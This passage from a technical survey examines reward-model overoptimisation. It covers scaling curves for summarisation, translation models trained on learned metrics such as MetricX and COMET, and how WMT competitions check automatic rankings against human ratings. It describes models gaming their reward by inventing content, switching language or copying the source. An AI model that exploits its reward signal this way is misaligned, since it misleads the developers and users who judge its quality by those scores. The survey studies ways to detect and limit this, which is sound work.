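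People compared summaries from models trained with different values of β to human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but with more, human preference fell while the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with what people preferred. Published samples from a model whose KL divergence from the original was about 250 were long, poor and full of quirks, but they still gave the rough gist of the post.

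The models used for the main results had moved much less, to KL divergences of 14 and 18, and human judgments confirmed that they had improved. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from length, because the tuned models wrote longer summaries, which the reward model favoured more than people did. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

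The team also optimised ROUGE and its reward models by best-of-N selection with up to 2,048 candidates. Human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE. A learned scorer can therefore be a much better reward than a string metric, although optimising either too far eventually lowers human preference.

### Curves fitted with a reward model in place of people

Finding the peak requires human ratings at many levels of optimisation, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood in for true quality.

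They measured the distance between the tuned model and the original by

d = √KL,

the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N this needs no experiment, because the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Sixteen candidates give d ≈ 1.35 and 1,000 give d ≈ 2.4. The gold score R, set to 0 for the original model, followed two different curves:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

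The constants a and b depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. In both formulas, a sets the initial benefit from optimisation and b sets how quickly that benefit wears off. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

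The proxy's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d at large distances, so a developer who saw only that score would have no sign that the gold score had peaked. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the position of the peak or the size of the gap between proxy and gold scores.

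A KL penalty did not help much either. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-N for a similar gain.

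The curve also gives a prediction for teams that retrain the reward model as they go. If a team covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a reward model fitted to fresh labels before each stage, the final gold score becomes

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining adds b d log k but leaves the a term unchanged, so it would not remove the steady overstatement from selecting on independent error. The prediction assumes that a and b are the same at every stage and that the distances are additive, and it must fail when the stages become very short.

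### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The gold model is itself a learned scorer and will have its own errors. Because the proxies learned from its labels, those errors count as truth in this experiment. If the gold model overrated long answers, for example, a system could improve its gold score by writing longer answers that people liked less. The curves measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. They don't show where human preference would peak, which could well be earlier.

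The gold and proxy models also had similar architectures. The gold model always picked the answer it scored higher, so its labels were more consistent than those of people, who disagree with each other and with themselves. If people can be misled by an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, replacing them with a model of their choices would not reveal this.

Later studies have extended the curves but still relied on models as judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from preference tuning that uses no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not prevent overoptimisation.

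*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It finds that performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant factor, allowing more divergence brings no further benefit. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises attainable performance by only about 41%. The law describes what good optimisation can achieve for a given amount of data, so a real training run can still do worse by going too far.

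### Preference tuning on translation metrics

Preference tuning trains on pairs selected beforehand using a metric, so it falls between data filtering and reinforcement learning. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) tested it on ALMA-13B, a language model specialised for translation. The researchers had three translations of each source sentence, by the model, GPT-4 and a person. They labelled the translation with the highest metric score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen translations with contrastive preference optimisation, which also trains the model to make the rejected ones less likely.

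The table gives the results for translation out of English when xCOMET chose the pairs.

| Training | xCOMET (QE) | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| Preference tuning | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| Preference tuning, with no human translations in the pool | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |

Preference tuning raised xCOMET more than any other method did, but it lowered chrF. CometKiwi, which was not used to choose the preference pairs but was trained on similar data, rose more than xCOMET. Removing the human translations from the pool reversed the fall in chrF but cut the CometKiwi gain by two thirds. The choice of candidates therefore affected the outcome at least as much as optimising xCOMET did. Without human ratings, it is unclear which model translates best.

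Preference tuning can lower scores on the same metric used to choose the preference pairs. When the pairs were chosen by chrF score, the human translation was always preferred, because it was also the reference for computing chrF. Tuning on those pairs lowered the chrF score on test data from 49.49 to 42.50, and scores on both neural metrics fell as well.

### Translation systems trained on learned scorers

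By 2025, learned scorers were common rewards in translation. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) tries BLEU, CometKiwi and their sum as rewards for a language model that reasons before it translates. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to translate video subtitles for the Chinese company Bilibili. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents WALAR, a method that uses MetricX to improve translation between languages with little parallel text.

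The table compares these last two projects with the preference-tuning study and Google's TranslateGemma.

| Source | Scorers that gave the reward or chose the pairs | Scorers that reported the result | Did people rate outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues | xCOMET, CometKiwi or chrF | The same three, MetricX, BLEU | No |
| Li and colleagues | Reward model trained to separate strong from weak translations and to predict BLEU | CometKiwi and GPT-4o, plus BLEU on WMT data | Yes, to check GPT-4o's scores |
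| Liu and colleagues | MetricX-24 (QE), word alignment, language check | BLEU variant, xCOMET, MetricX-24, Gemini 3 Flash | Yes |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | MetricX-24 (QE), two judges, chrF, general reward model | MetricX-24, COMET22 | Yes, professional MQM ratings in ten language pairs |

In all four sources, at least one evaluation scorer was also in the reward or closely related to it. Liu and colleagues gave MetricX the reference translation only during evaluation, but they used the same MetricX weights in training.

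Li and colleagues observed drift directly. Their first reward model learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from those of the weaker Qwen2.5-7B with 99.5% accuracy, though any stylistic difference between the two models would be enough to achieve this. When they used this reward model for reinforcement learning, the score it gave rose throughout training. In a separate evaluation by GPT-4o, the trained model first approached the quality of GPT-4o's translations, then fell further behind. The model had learned to add content that was not in the source, and ended up worse than a model trained simply to imitate GPT-4o's translations.

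To solve this, the team alternated between training the translator and retraining the reward model on the translator's latest outputs. This resembles the staged training in Gao and colleagues' formula, except that the team labelled the new pairs without anyone comparing the translations. It always marked the stronger translator's version as better, apart from pairs it discarded as too similar. Retraining on these labels alone was unstable, so the team added the BLEU prediction to steady it. GPT-4o also wrote the subtitle translations that served as targets, so its scores may favour a system that has learned to write like GPT-4o.

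Liu and colleagues found several kinds of bad translation that MetricX-24 scored well, although it had been the leading QE metric in the 2024 WMT competition. In one example, a model was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. On a scale from −25 to 0, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase, and −2.05 to a Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety. Training with MetricX as the only reward amplified these flaws, and in some language directions the model learned to repeat the source sentence.

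WALAR adds two checks. An output in the wrong language gets the minimum reward of −25. Otherwise the reward is

MetricX score + 20 × F1,

where F1 measures how completely the words of the source and the translation can be matched to each other. Omitted content leaves source words unmatched, and invented content leaves words in the translation unmatched. Liu and colleagues trained three models this way and report gains across 1,414 language directions. They also gave wrong-language outputs the minimum score in the evaluation, so the neural metrics could not reward that error there. These checks address the failures the team had noticed, and a model trained for longer might find others.

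### TranslateGemma's human ratings

TranslateGemma has the most detailed human evaluation of these projects. On the automatic tests, its 27-billion-parameter version had a MetricX error score of 3.09, down from 4.04 for Gemma 3, the model it was built from. COMET22 rose from 83.1 to 84.4, and MetricX improved in all 55 language pairs. Professional translators also rated outputs on texts from the 2025 WMT competition, with the same person rating every system's version of a document. In these human ratings, lower scores are better.

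| Language pair | Gemma 3, 27B | TranslateGemma, 27B | TranslateGemma, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
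| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

Human raters confirmed an improvement for the 27B model in seven of the ten pairs. This is good evidence that training with learned scorers can improve a strong modern system. However, the ratings reflect the whole training process, including supervised training on translations that MetricX had selected, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

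Human ratings also improved less than the metric scores. Averaged over the ten pairs, the MQM error score fell by 9%, from 6.43 to 5.85, while MetricX fell by 24%. This comparison is rough because the texts and most of the language pairs differed. For English to German, MetricX fell by 27%, but people rated the tuned model about the same as the original.

Translation from Japanese to English got worse. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* attributes this to mistranslated names, since the other error categories improved. Amrhein and Sennrich had found that COMET penalises wrong names too little. MetricX may share this weakness, though nobody tested that here.

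Both MetricX and COMET22 ranked the tuned 12B model above the untuned 27B model, with scores of 3.60 against 4.04 on MetricX and 83.5 against 83.1 on COMET22. But the professional translators found more errors in the 12B model's output in seven of the ten pairs, and fewer in only two. Its average error score was 7.94, against 6.43 for the untuned 27B model. A metric that overrates tuned systems would cause this reversal, but it could also have happened because the WMT texts were harder for small models. In either case, COMET22's ranking disagreed with the translators', even though COMET22 was not part of the reward.

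On a test of translating text inside images, tuning improved the 12B model's MetricX score from 2.33 to 2.08 but worsened its COMET22 score from 74.9 to 72.8. A developer can use such disagreements between metrics to decide where human ratings would be most useful.

### Measuring drift at checkpoints

A developer can detect drift by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at several points in training and having people rate each one's outputs. Every checkpoint should translate or summarise the same texts, none of which were used in training. The made-up results below illustrate this, with all changes measured from the start of training.

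| Checkpoint | Rise in training score | Rise in human rating | Human rise per score point since the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The metric has drifted by checkpoint 2, although human ratings are still rising. At checkpoint 3 the system is worse than at checkpoint 2 but still better than at the start. If people had rated only the original and final systems, they would have confirmed an improvement, and the developer would not have known that the last third of training had made the system worse.

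This comparison needs a lot of ratings. If people compare each checkpoint's outputs with the original's on 400 texts, the share of wins has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,600 texts, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the fall would be fairly clear. Having the same people rate all the checkpoints on the same texts makes the test more sensitive. Because the highest-rated checkpoint may have scored well partly by chance, its final estimate should come from new ratings.

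The developer should also measure how well the metric ranks outputs from the same checkpoint. Stiennon and colleagues published the figures needed for this. They hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries in which both summaries came from the same model. The labelers compared pairs from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, then pairs from the version tuned on the reward model of the same size. The first two columns of figures below show the labelers' agreement rates.

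| Compared with a labeler's choice | Agreement before tuning | Agreement after tuning | Estimated accuracy before | Estimated accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% | 82% | 73% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 81% | 77% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% | 77% | 66% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 61% | 50% |

The fall in the reward models' agreement may not be drift, because the labelers also agreed less with one another. The tuned model's summaries were probably closer in quality and so harder to compare. If each labeler picks the better summary with probability p, independently of the others, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A metric with accuracy q agrees with a labeler with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Solving these equations gives the two columns of estimated accuracy, which allow for the harder comparisons.

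On this estimate, the 6.7B reward model's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, while ROUGE went from slightly useful to no better than chance. The estimate for the reward model is very uncertain because the labelers' agreement rate after tuning has a standard error of 5.9 points. Moving that rate up or down by one standard error changes the reward model's final accuracy to 72% or 91%, but barely changes the result for ROUGE. A team that wants to detect moderate drift therefore needs many texts that more than one person has rated.

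Agreement between the metric and human raters on one checkpoint's outputs can't replace a human comparison between checkpoints. If the tuned system has learned a phrasing that the metric overrates and uses it in every output, the error cancels when the metric compares two of those outputs. It appears only when people compare the new outputs with older ones.

Raters' standards may also shift over a long project, which would look like a change in the metric. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches. The preference between these two fixed sources stayed roughly constant, so the raters' standards had probably not changed much. A team that has already saved all its checkpoints can instead mix the checkpoints' outputs into a single batch.

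Between rounds of human rating, simple automatic checks can catch the worst failures. A developer can count how often the system gives the same output for different inputs, which would have exposed the BLEURT hotel review immediately. Checking the language of each output and how much of it copies the source would catch two of the failures found with MetricX. But such checks detect only errors someone has anticipated. For example, Li and colleagues saw no significant abnormality in translation length while their model was learning to invent content.

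## Translation competitions in which people check the automatic ranking

WMT's yearly translation competition compares dozens of systems from independent teams on the same unseen texts. Each team decides whether to tune its system on metrics. In 2024 and 2025 the organisers published an automatic ranking first and a human ranking later, so readers can check how the top system in the automatic ranking placed in the human one.

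### The automatic leaders of 2024 and 2025

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition covering 11 language pairs, in which professional annotators rated translations using the ESA protocol. Tower-v2, which used COMET-based MBR decoding, ranked first on automatic metrics in every pair, including English to Chinese, where the annotators preferred GPT-4.

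In 2025 Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with only 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. But human evaluation put it considerably below the top-rated systems, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 of the 16 pairs that people rated. Another 15 pairs had only an automatic evaluation, so nobody checked about half of Shy-hunyuan-MT's first places.

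The automatic ranking overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT by placing it above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the system was still good for its size. WMT has a "constrained" category for models with at most 20 billion parameters, public training data and openly released weights. In this category, the winning cluster is the group of top systems that the human ratings can't reliably separate. Shy-hunyuan-MT was in it for 10 language pairs, and no other constrained system did better. The organisers recommended it to the 2026 teams as a model to build on.

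### How AUTORANK combined five scorers

The 2025 organisers knew that teams might have tuned their systems on metrics, so they combined several scorers in a ranking called AUTORANK. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe the method. For most language pairs it used five scorers:

- CometKiwi, a QE metric
- xCOMET and MetricX, both given a reference translation
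- GEMBA-ESA, a language-model judge without a reference, run once on GPT-4.1 and once on Command A, a model from the company Cohere

The organisers averaged each scorer's results over the test set, which gave every system s a score x. They then put the scorers on a common scale by computing

z = (x − median) / (best − 25th percentile),

where the median, the best score and the 25th percentile come from all the systems' scores on that metric. Dividing by the distance from the 25th percentile to the top, rather than from the very bottom, stops one terrible system from squeezing all the others together. AUTORANK is the plain average of the five z values, stretched so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

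The results for English to Egyptian Arabic, which had 37 systems, show how Shy-hunyuan-MT beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, with MetricX's sign reversed so that higher is better.

| Scorer | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best minus 25th percentile | Scaled lead of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.132 | +0.80 |
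| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.168 | +0.72 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | 4.2 | +0.45 |
| GEMBA-ESA on Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | 21.3 | −0.15 |
| GEMBA-ESA on GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 28.4 | −0.33 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's average lead over Gemini is 0.30, and its lead over the worst system, Mistral-7B, is 2.30. Gemini's AUTORANK should therefore be about 1 + 36 × 0.30/2.30 ≈ 5.7. The published value is 5.6, and the difference comes from rounding in the published scores. AUTORANK is a rescaled score, not a placing, and Gemini came eighth in this language pair.

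Both judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but all three fitted metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, and by larger margins. The judges' scores made up 40% of the total weight, and Gemini would have come out ahead only if they had made up about 73%. The three fitted metrics were trained on similar human ratings, so any error they shared affected 60% of the weight.

The same pattern was weaker in English to Czech. Shy-hunyuan-MT led Gemini on CometKiwi (0.658 to 0.633), xCOMET (0.639 to 0.574) and MetricX (−5.5 to −6.2). The Command A judge scored the two systems almost equally, and the GPT-4.1 judge scored Gemini 2.1 points higher.

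The organisers included the judges partly to reduce the bias toward systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, but they noted that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward. Both judge models also competed as translation systems. The fitted metrics were even easier to tune on, since anyone can download them, and the organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data. Those scores came from the 2022 version and AUTORANK used a later, larger one, but a team that filtered its data with them was already selecting data that scored well on a closely related metric.

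### Tuning or an ordinary winner's curse

Even if nobody tuned on the metrics, the top system in any automatic ranking is likely to be overrated, like the best of sixteen candidates. A lower place in the human ranking is therefore not enough to show that its developers exploited the metrics.

Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in almost every language pair. Luck that varied by pair would have produced different leaders, so the result suggests something constant, either high quality or a habit that the metrics overrate. The human ratings show that quality can't be the whole explanation. Tuning on learned scorers is a likely source of such a habit, though a system's style could also suit the metrics by accident. The scores alone can't show which learned scorers, if any, the developers used in training.

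Shy-hunyuan-MT failed to win only one pair, the one with Bhojpuri, where it came 21st of 35 systems. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages with the fewest resources, the organisers used only chrF++ because they considered the learned scorers unproven. The Bhojpuri result seems to fit the tuning explanation, but the model may just have been weak in Bhojpuri, since it must have come first on chrF++ in Maasai if Bhojpuri was its only defeat.

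Comparing two versions of one model removes some of these differences. Command A competed both in its general form and as CommandA-WMT, apparently a version Cohere adapted for the competition. Both had 111 billion parameters.

| Language pair and system | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Command A judge | GPT-4.1 judge | AUTORANK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic, Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 8.3 |
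| Egyptian Arabic, CommandA-WMT | 0.621 | 0.311 | −7.0 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| Czech, Command A | 0.609 | 0.524 | −7.6 | 78.2 | 82.5 | 8.6 |
| Czech, CommandA-WMT | 0.645 | 0.594 | −6.0 | 81.3 | 86.2 | 3.5 |

All five scorers gave the adapted version a higher score in Czech, which is moderately good evidence of a real improvement. In Egyptian Arabic, the GPT-4.1 judge scored it 4.6 points lower, while the other four scored it higher. AUTORANK improved by about the same amount in both languages, so the combined number alone does not show this disagreement. Without human ratings of the two versions, it is unclear which of the Arabic scores were right.

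### Automatic scores also chose the systems that people rated

In 2025 the organisers could not afford to have people rate every system from all 36 teams, so they typically selected 18 systems per language pair. They took the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places with the best of all the others. AUTORANK also served as the official final result for every system left out, including 19 of the 37 systems in Egyptian Arabic.

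For Egyptian Arabic, a single scorer determined which of two systems received a human evaluation. Command A was the last unconstrained system selected, with an AUTORANK of 8.3, and AyaExpanse-32B missed out with 8.4. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all ranked AyaExpanse-32B higher, while the two judges ranked Command A higher. One of those judges ran on Command A itself, and recomputing the average without it puts AyaExpanse-32B ahead.

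This selection makes the human check one-sided. People can discover that the metrics overrated a system, because that system gets into the human evaluation. But they never rate an unconstrained system that the metrics underrate badly enough, so its mistaken automatic rank becomes its official result. For example, if a team produced unusually good translations in a style that the fitted metrics score poorly, its low AUTORANK could keep it out of the human evaluation while a tuned competitor took the place.

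The same selection also affects studies of the metrics, because those studies use the competition's human ratings. Those ratings cover few systems that the metrics scored poorly, so researchers can't use them to learn how often the metrics scored such systems too low.

### The new procedure in 2026

In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all systems, without using automatic metrics to reduce the number first. WMT (2026) added that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. The organisers reserved the right to remove obviously broken systems and, if there were too many entries, the worst unconstrained ones.

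To make this affordable, the organisers planned to use dynamic sampling, which WMT (2026) describes as rating weaker systems "less and less". The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the competition's findings paper as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, which suggests that they carried out the plan.

Dynamic sampling can introduce a small error if the number of later ratings depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a system's first batch of ratings is equally likely to come out 2 points too high or 2 points too low, and the system gets a second batch of the same size only if the first is too high. The second batch then reduces the error from +2 to +1 on average, but after a bad start the error stays at −2. The average error is therefore −0.5, even though each rating is unbiased. This error lowers the scores of systems that have bad luck in their early human ratings, whether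 or not they were tuned on a metric.

Without a preliminary ranking, teams had to find their own evidence for the papers describing their systems. Wang and colleagues used a language-model judge to compare their system, Lumen, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Qwen3.7-Max. The change in procedure therefore protected the official evaluation from automatic scores, but teams could still publish comparisons based on such scores before the human results came out.

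### Human ratings of a system that MetricX helped to build

The 2026 ratings include an unusually well-documented case of selection by a metric. Many language pairs had no human reference translations, so *In the Blind* built substitutes. Seven models translated each document, some of them with several prompts, giving up to 26 candidates. *In the Blind* chose the final version mainly by the QE form of MetricX-24, with a penalty for translations in the wrong language. It also entered this selection in the competition as a system called PseudoRef, and people rated 2,292 of its documents.

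The table groups PseudoRef's translations by the model that generated them. The MetricX errors cover every translation each model generated for these documents, while the human scores cover only those the researchers selected.

| Model | Documents selected from it | Average MetricX error | Average human rating (ESA, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 564 | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 578 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
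| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 506 | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 377 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 122 | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya-Expanse | 89 | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 13.03 | 62.6 |

MetricX rated TranslateGemma best, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but people rated its selected translations about 25 points lower than theirs. TranslateGemma's developers had used MetricX-24 both to select its training data and as a reward. One would expect this gap if the training had led TranslateGemma to produce translations with features that MetricX overrates.

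MetricX gave its highest score to a candidate from one of the five open models on 1,579 of the 2,292 documents. On those documents, PseudoRef averaged 69.8 and Gemini's own competition entry averaged 80.8. On the other 713, where MetricX scored a GPT-5.5 or Gemini candidate highest, the averages were 83.1 and 84.3. Harder documents don't fully explain PseudoRef's lower average on the first group, because Gemini's average differed much less between the two groups. The researchers roughly estimate that PseudoRef would have scored 81.3 overall, instead of 75.9, if it had always used a GPT-5.5 or Gemini translation.

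The comparison still can't isolate any effect of tuning on MetricX, because the 25-point gap combines it with other effects. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran with their own fixed prompts, while the other five models received the competition's instructions, such as which glossary or level of formality to use. WMT had said that failing to follow these instructions would count as an error, but MetricX did not check for such errors. MetricX also scored spoken texts one utterance at a time, while raters saw each text whole. And because the researchers chose translations with low MetricX error scores, they probably chose the ones that MetricX overrated most.

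PseudoRef also shows how interference can enter through the references. A reference set can rank systems well in general and still favour one that helped to write it. When the researchers used chrF to compare competing systems with PseudoRef's translations, GPT-5.5 came first with 64.0, but people ranked it eighth. GPT-5.5 had written about 23% of those references, so its translations shared more wording with them. On segments that also had a human reference, the PseudoRef references still ranked 30 systems about as well as the human ones did. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.83 for the PseudoRef references and 0.82 for the human ones, on a scale where 1 means the same order.

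### Learned scorers in strong entries

Some of the strongest 2026 entries also relied on learned scorers. Lumen, a 14-billion-parameter system tuned with a language-model judge, was among the six strongest participants that *In the Blind* used for comparison. On segments rated for both PseudoRef and each competitor, human raters scored Lumen within about two points of Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ratings are good evidence that Lumen translates well, but they don't show how much the judge's reward contributed without ratings of an untuned version.

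Another of the six was UvA-MT, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare candidate translations in pairs. Before choosing this method, the team tested various scorers on human ratings from the 2025 competition (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*). For each source text, they randomly drew eight translations by different systems and compared how well the scorers reproduced the human ranking. The table gives the share of texts for which each scorer's first choice was also the raters' favourite. Picking at random would succeed 12.5% of the time.

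| Scorer | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.7% | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24 (largest version) | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 15.2% | 11.0% |

The metrics may have done so poorly partly because some of the 2025 systems had been optimised for them. The judges did clearly better for Russian, but even they missed the raters' favourite nearly two thirds of the time. UvA-MT's strong result in 2026 is weak evidence for its selection method, because its candidates came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, which might have done about as well without selection.

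### How firm the human ranking is

The human ranking is also uncertain. In 2025, human translations were in the winning cluster for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Some systems may have been better than the human translators, but weak references or raters who missed subtle errors could also explain this result.

A system's place in the 2026 human ranking can also depend heavily on how its ratings are averaged. PseudoRef came 13th of 44 systems when the researchers averaged over segments and 20th when they averaged over documents. It was weakest on spoken texts, which made up 20% of its rated segments but 66% of its documents, because a spoken text is always one segment, whereas a software document can contain up to 37. The same change in averaging moved machine translations that people had corrected from eighth place to second. Even when the researchers averaged only over segments, resampling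 the ratings moved PseudoRef between 11th and 15th place. A fall of two or three places between an automatic and a human ranking may therefore mean very little.

Translations that people had written from scratch came first under both methods. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the automatic scorer FACET had placed them much lower, with an average rank of 13.3 across the language pairs where they appeared, compared with 1.3 for the corrected machine translations. The two rankings cover different sets of language pairs and texts, so the exact places aren't comparable, but the large gap suggests that FACET underrated translations written from scratch. A system that leads the automatic ranking could then appear to have passed human translators when people would still prefer the human translation.

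## Tests of the remedies: other metrics, ensembles, corrections and human samples

A developer who has just tuned a model on a learned scorer can check the gain with little effort by reporting a different metric, combining several scorers or correcting the inflated score. Having people rate a small sample takes slightly more effort.

### Reporting a different metric

A held-out scorer is a sound check only if its errors are unrelated to those of the training scorer, and the correlation between their scores isn't enough to establish that. COMET and BLEURT have a correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same source. If quality were all they had in common, this figure would be the product of their correlations with quality, so each would need to be about 0.87. COMET22 reached 0.61 against human ratings at WMT in 2026. The texts were different, and noise in the ratings lowers the figure,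 but noise would have to make up about half the variance in the ratings to explain the whole gap. That is possible for single ratings, so shared error is likely but not certain.

The correlations that Pombal and colleagues published also suggest that metrics may share errors when they use the same reference translation. COMET has a correlation of 0.67 with chrF, which uses the reference, but only 0.56 with CometKiwi, which belongs to COMET's own family but doesn't use the reference. Any two metrics that use the same reference may both overrate a translation that happens to copy the reference's wording. A developer looking for an independent check should therefore consider a metric's inputs as well as its family.

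Pombal and colleagues used human ratings from WMT24 to test the usual advice. COMET was the metric to avoid because Tower-v2 had used it to choose its translations. They computed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which measures how well a metric agrees with people about whole systems, for every pair of systems that included Tower-v2, across 11 language pairs. They then repeated this for the pairs that compared Tower-v2 with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

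| Metric | SPA, Tower-v2 against all systems | SPA, Tower-v2 against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which chose Tower-v2's output | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Switching to another neural metric didn't help. Among the strong systems, the four neural metrics had identical accuracy to four decimal places in eight of the 11 language pairs, which would happen if all four ranked the systems in the same order with near certainty. COMET's lead over the others comes almost entirely from Czech to Ukrainian. All four had an SPA of 0.30 for English to Japanese and about 0.21 for Japanese to Chinese, so they ranked most pairs of systems in the wrong order, with high statistical confidence. A developer who checked COMET against the other three would have found that they agreed.

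chrF did much better in those two language pairs, at 0.70 and 0.79, but scored only 0.02 for English to Czech. Selecting with COMET tends to lower chrF, so chrF probably ranked Tower-v2 low whether or not people did. Its average of 0.456 is worse than the minimum of 0.5 for a scorer that gives every system the same score.

A held-out score is more informative when it falls than when it rises. *MT-R1-Zero* used CometKiwi as a reward, and *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* reproduces that training with a larger version of CometKiwi. For English to Chinese, the resulting 3-billion-parameter model scored below the standard Qwen2.5 model of the same size on all five held-out metrics. One of these was xCOMET, which is related to the reward, and on it the trained model scored 69.8 and the standard model 70.9. An error shared with the reward would have raised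 the trained model's xCOMET score, so the lower score is good evidence that the training did harm, although the standard model may not have been the exact starting point. With 7 billion parameters, xCOMET rose from 73.6 to 78.0 while BLEU fell from 35.2 to 27.8, and the metrics can't show whether that model improved.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several scorers make different mistakes, a combination of them should be harder to exploit than any one alone. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three rules for combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A made-up example with three reward models shows how the rules differ.

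| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
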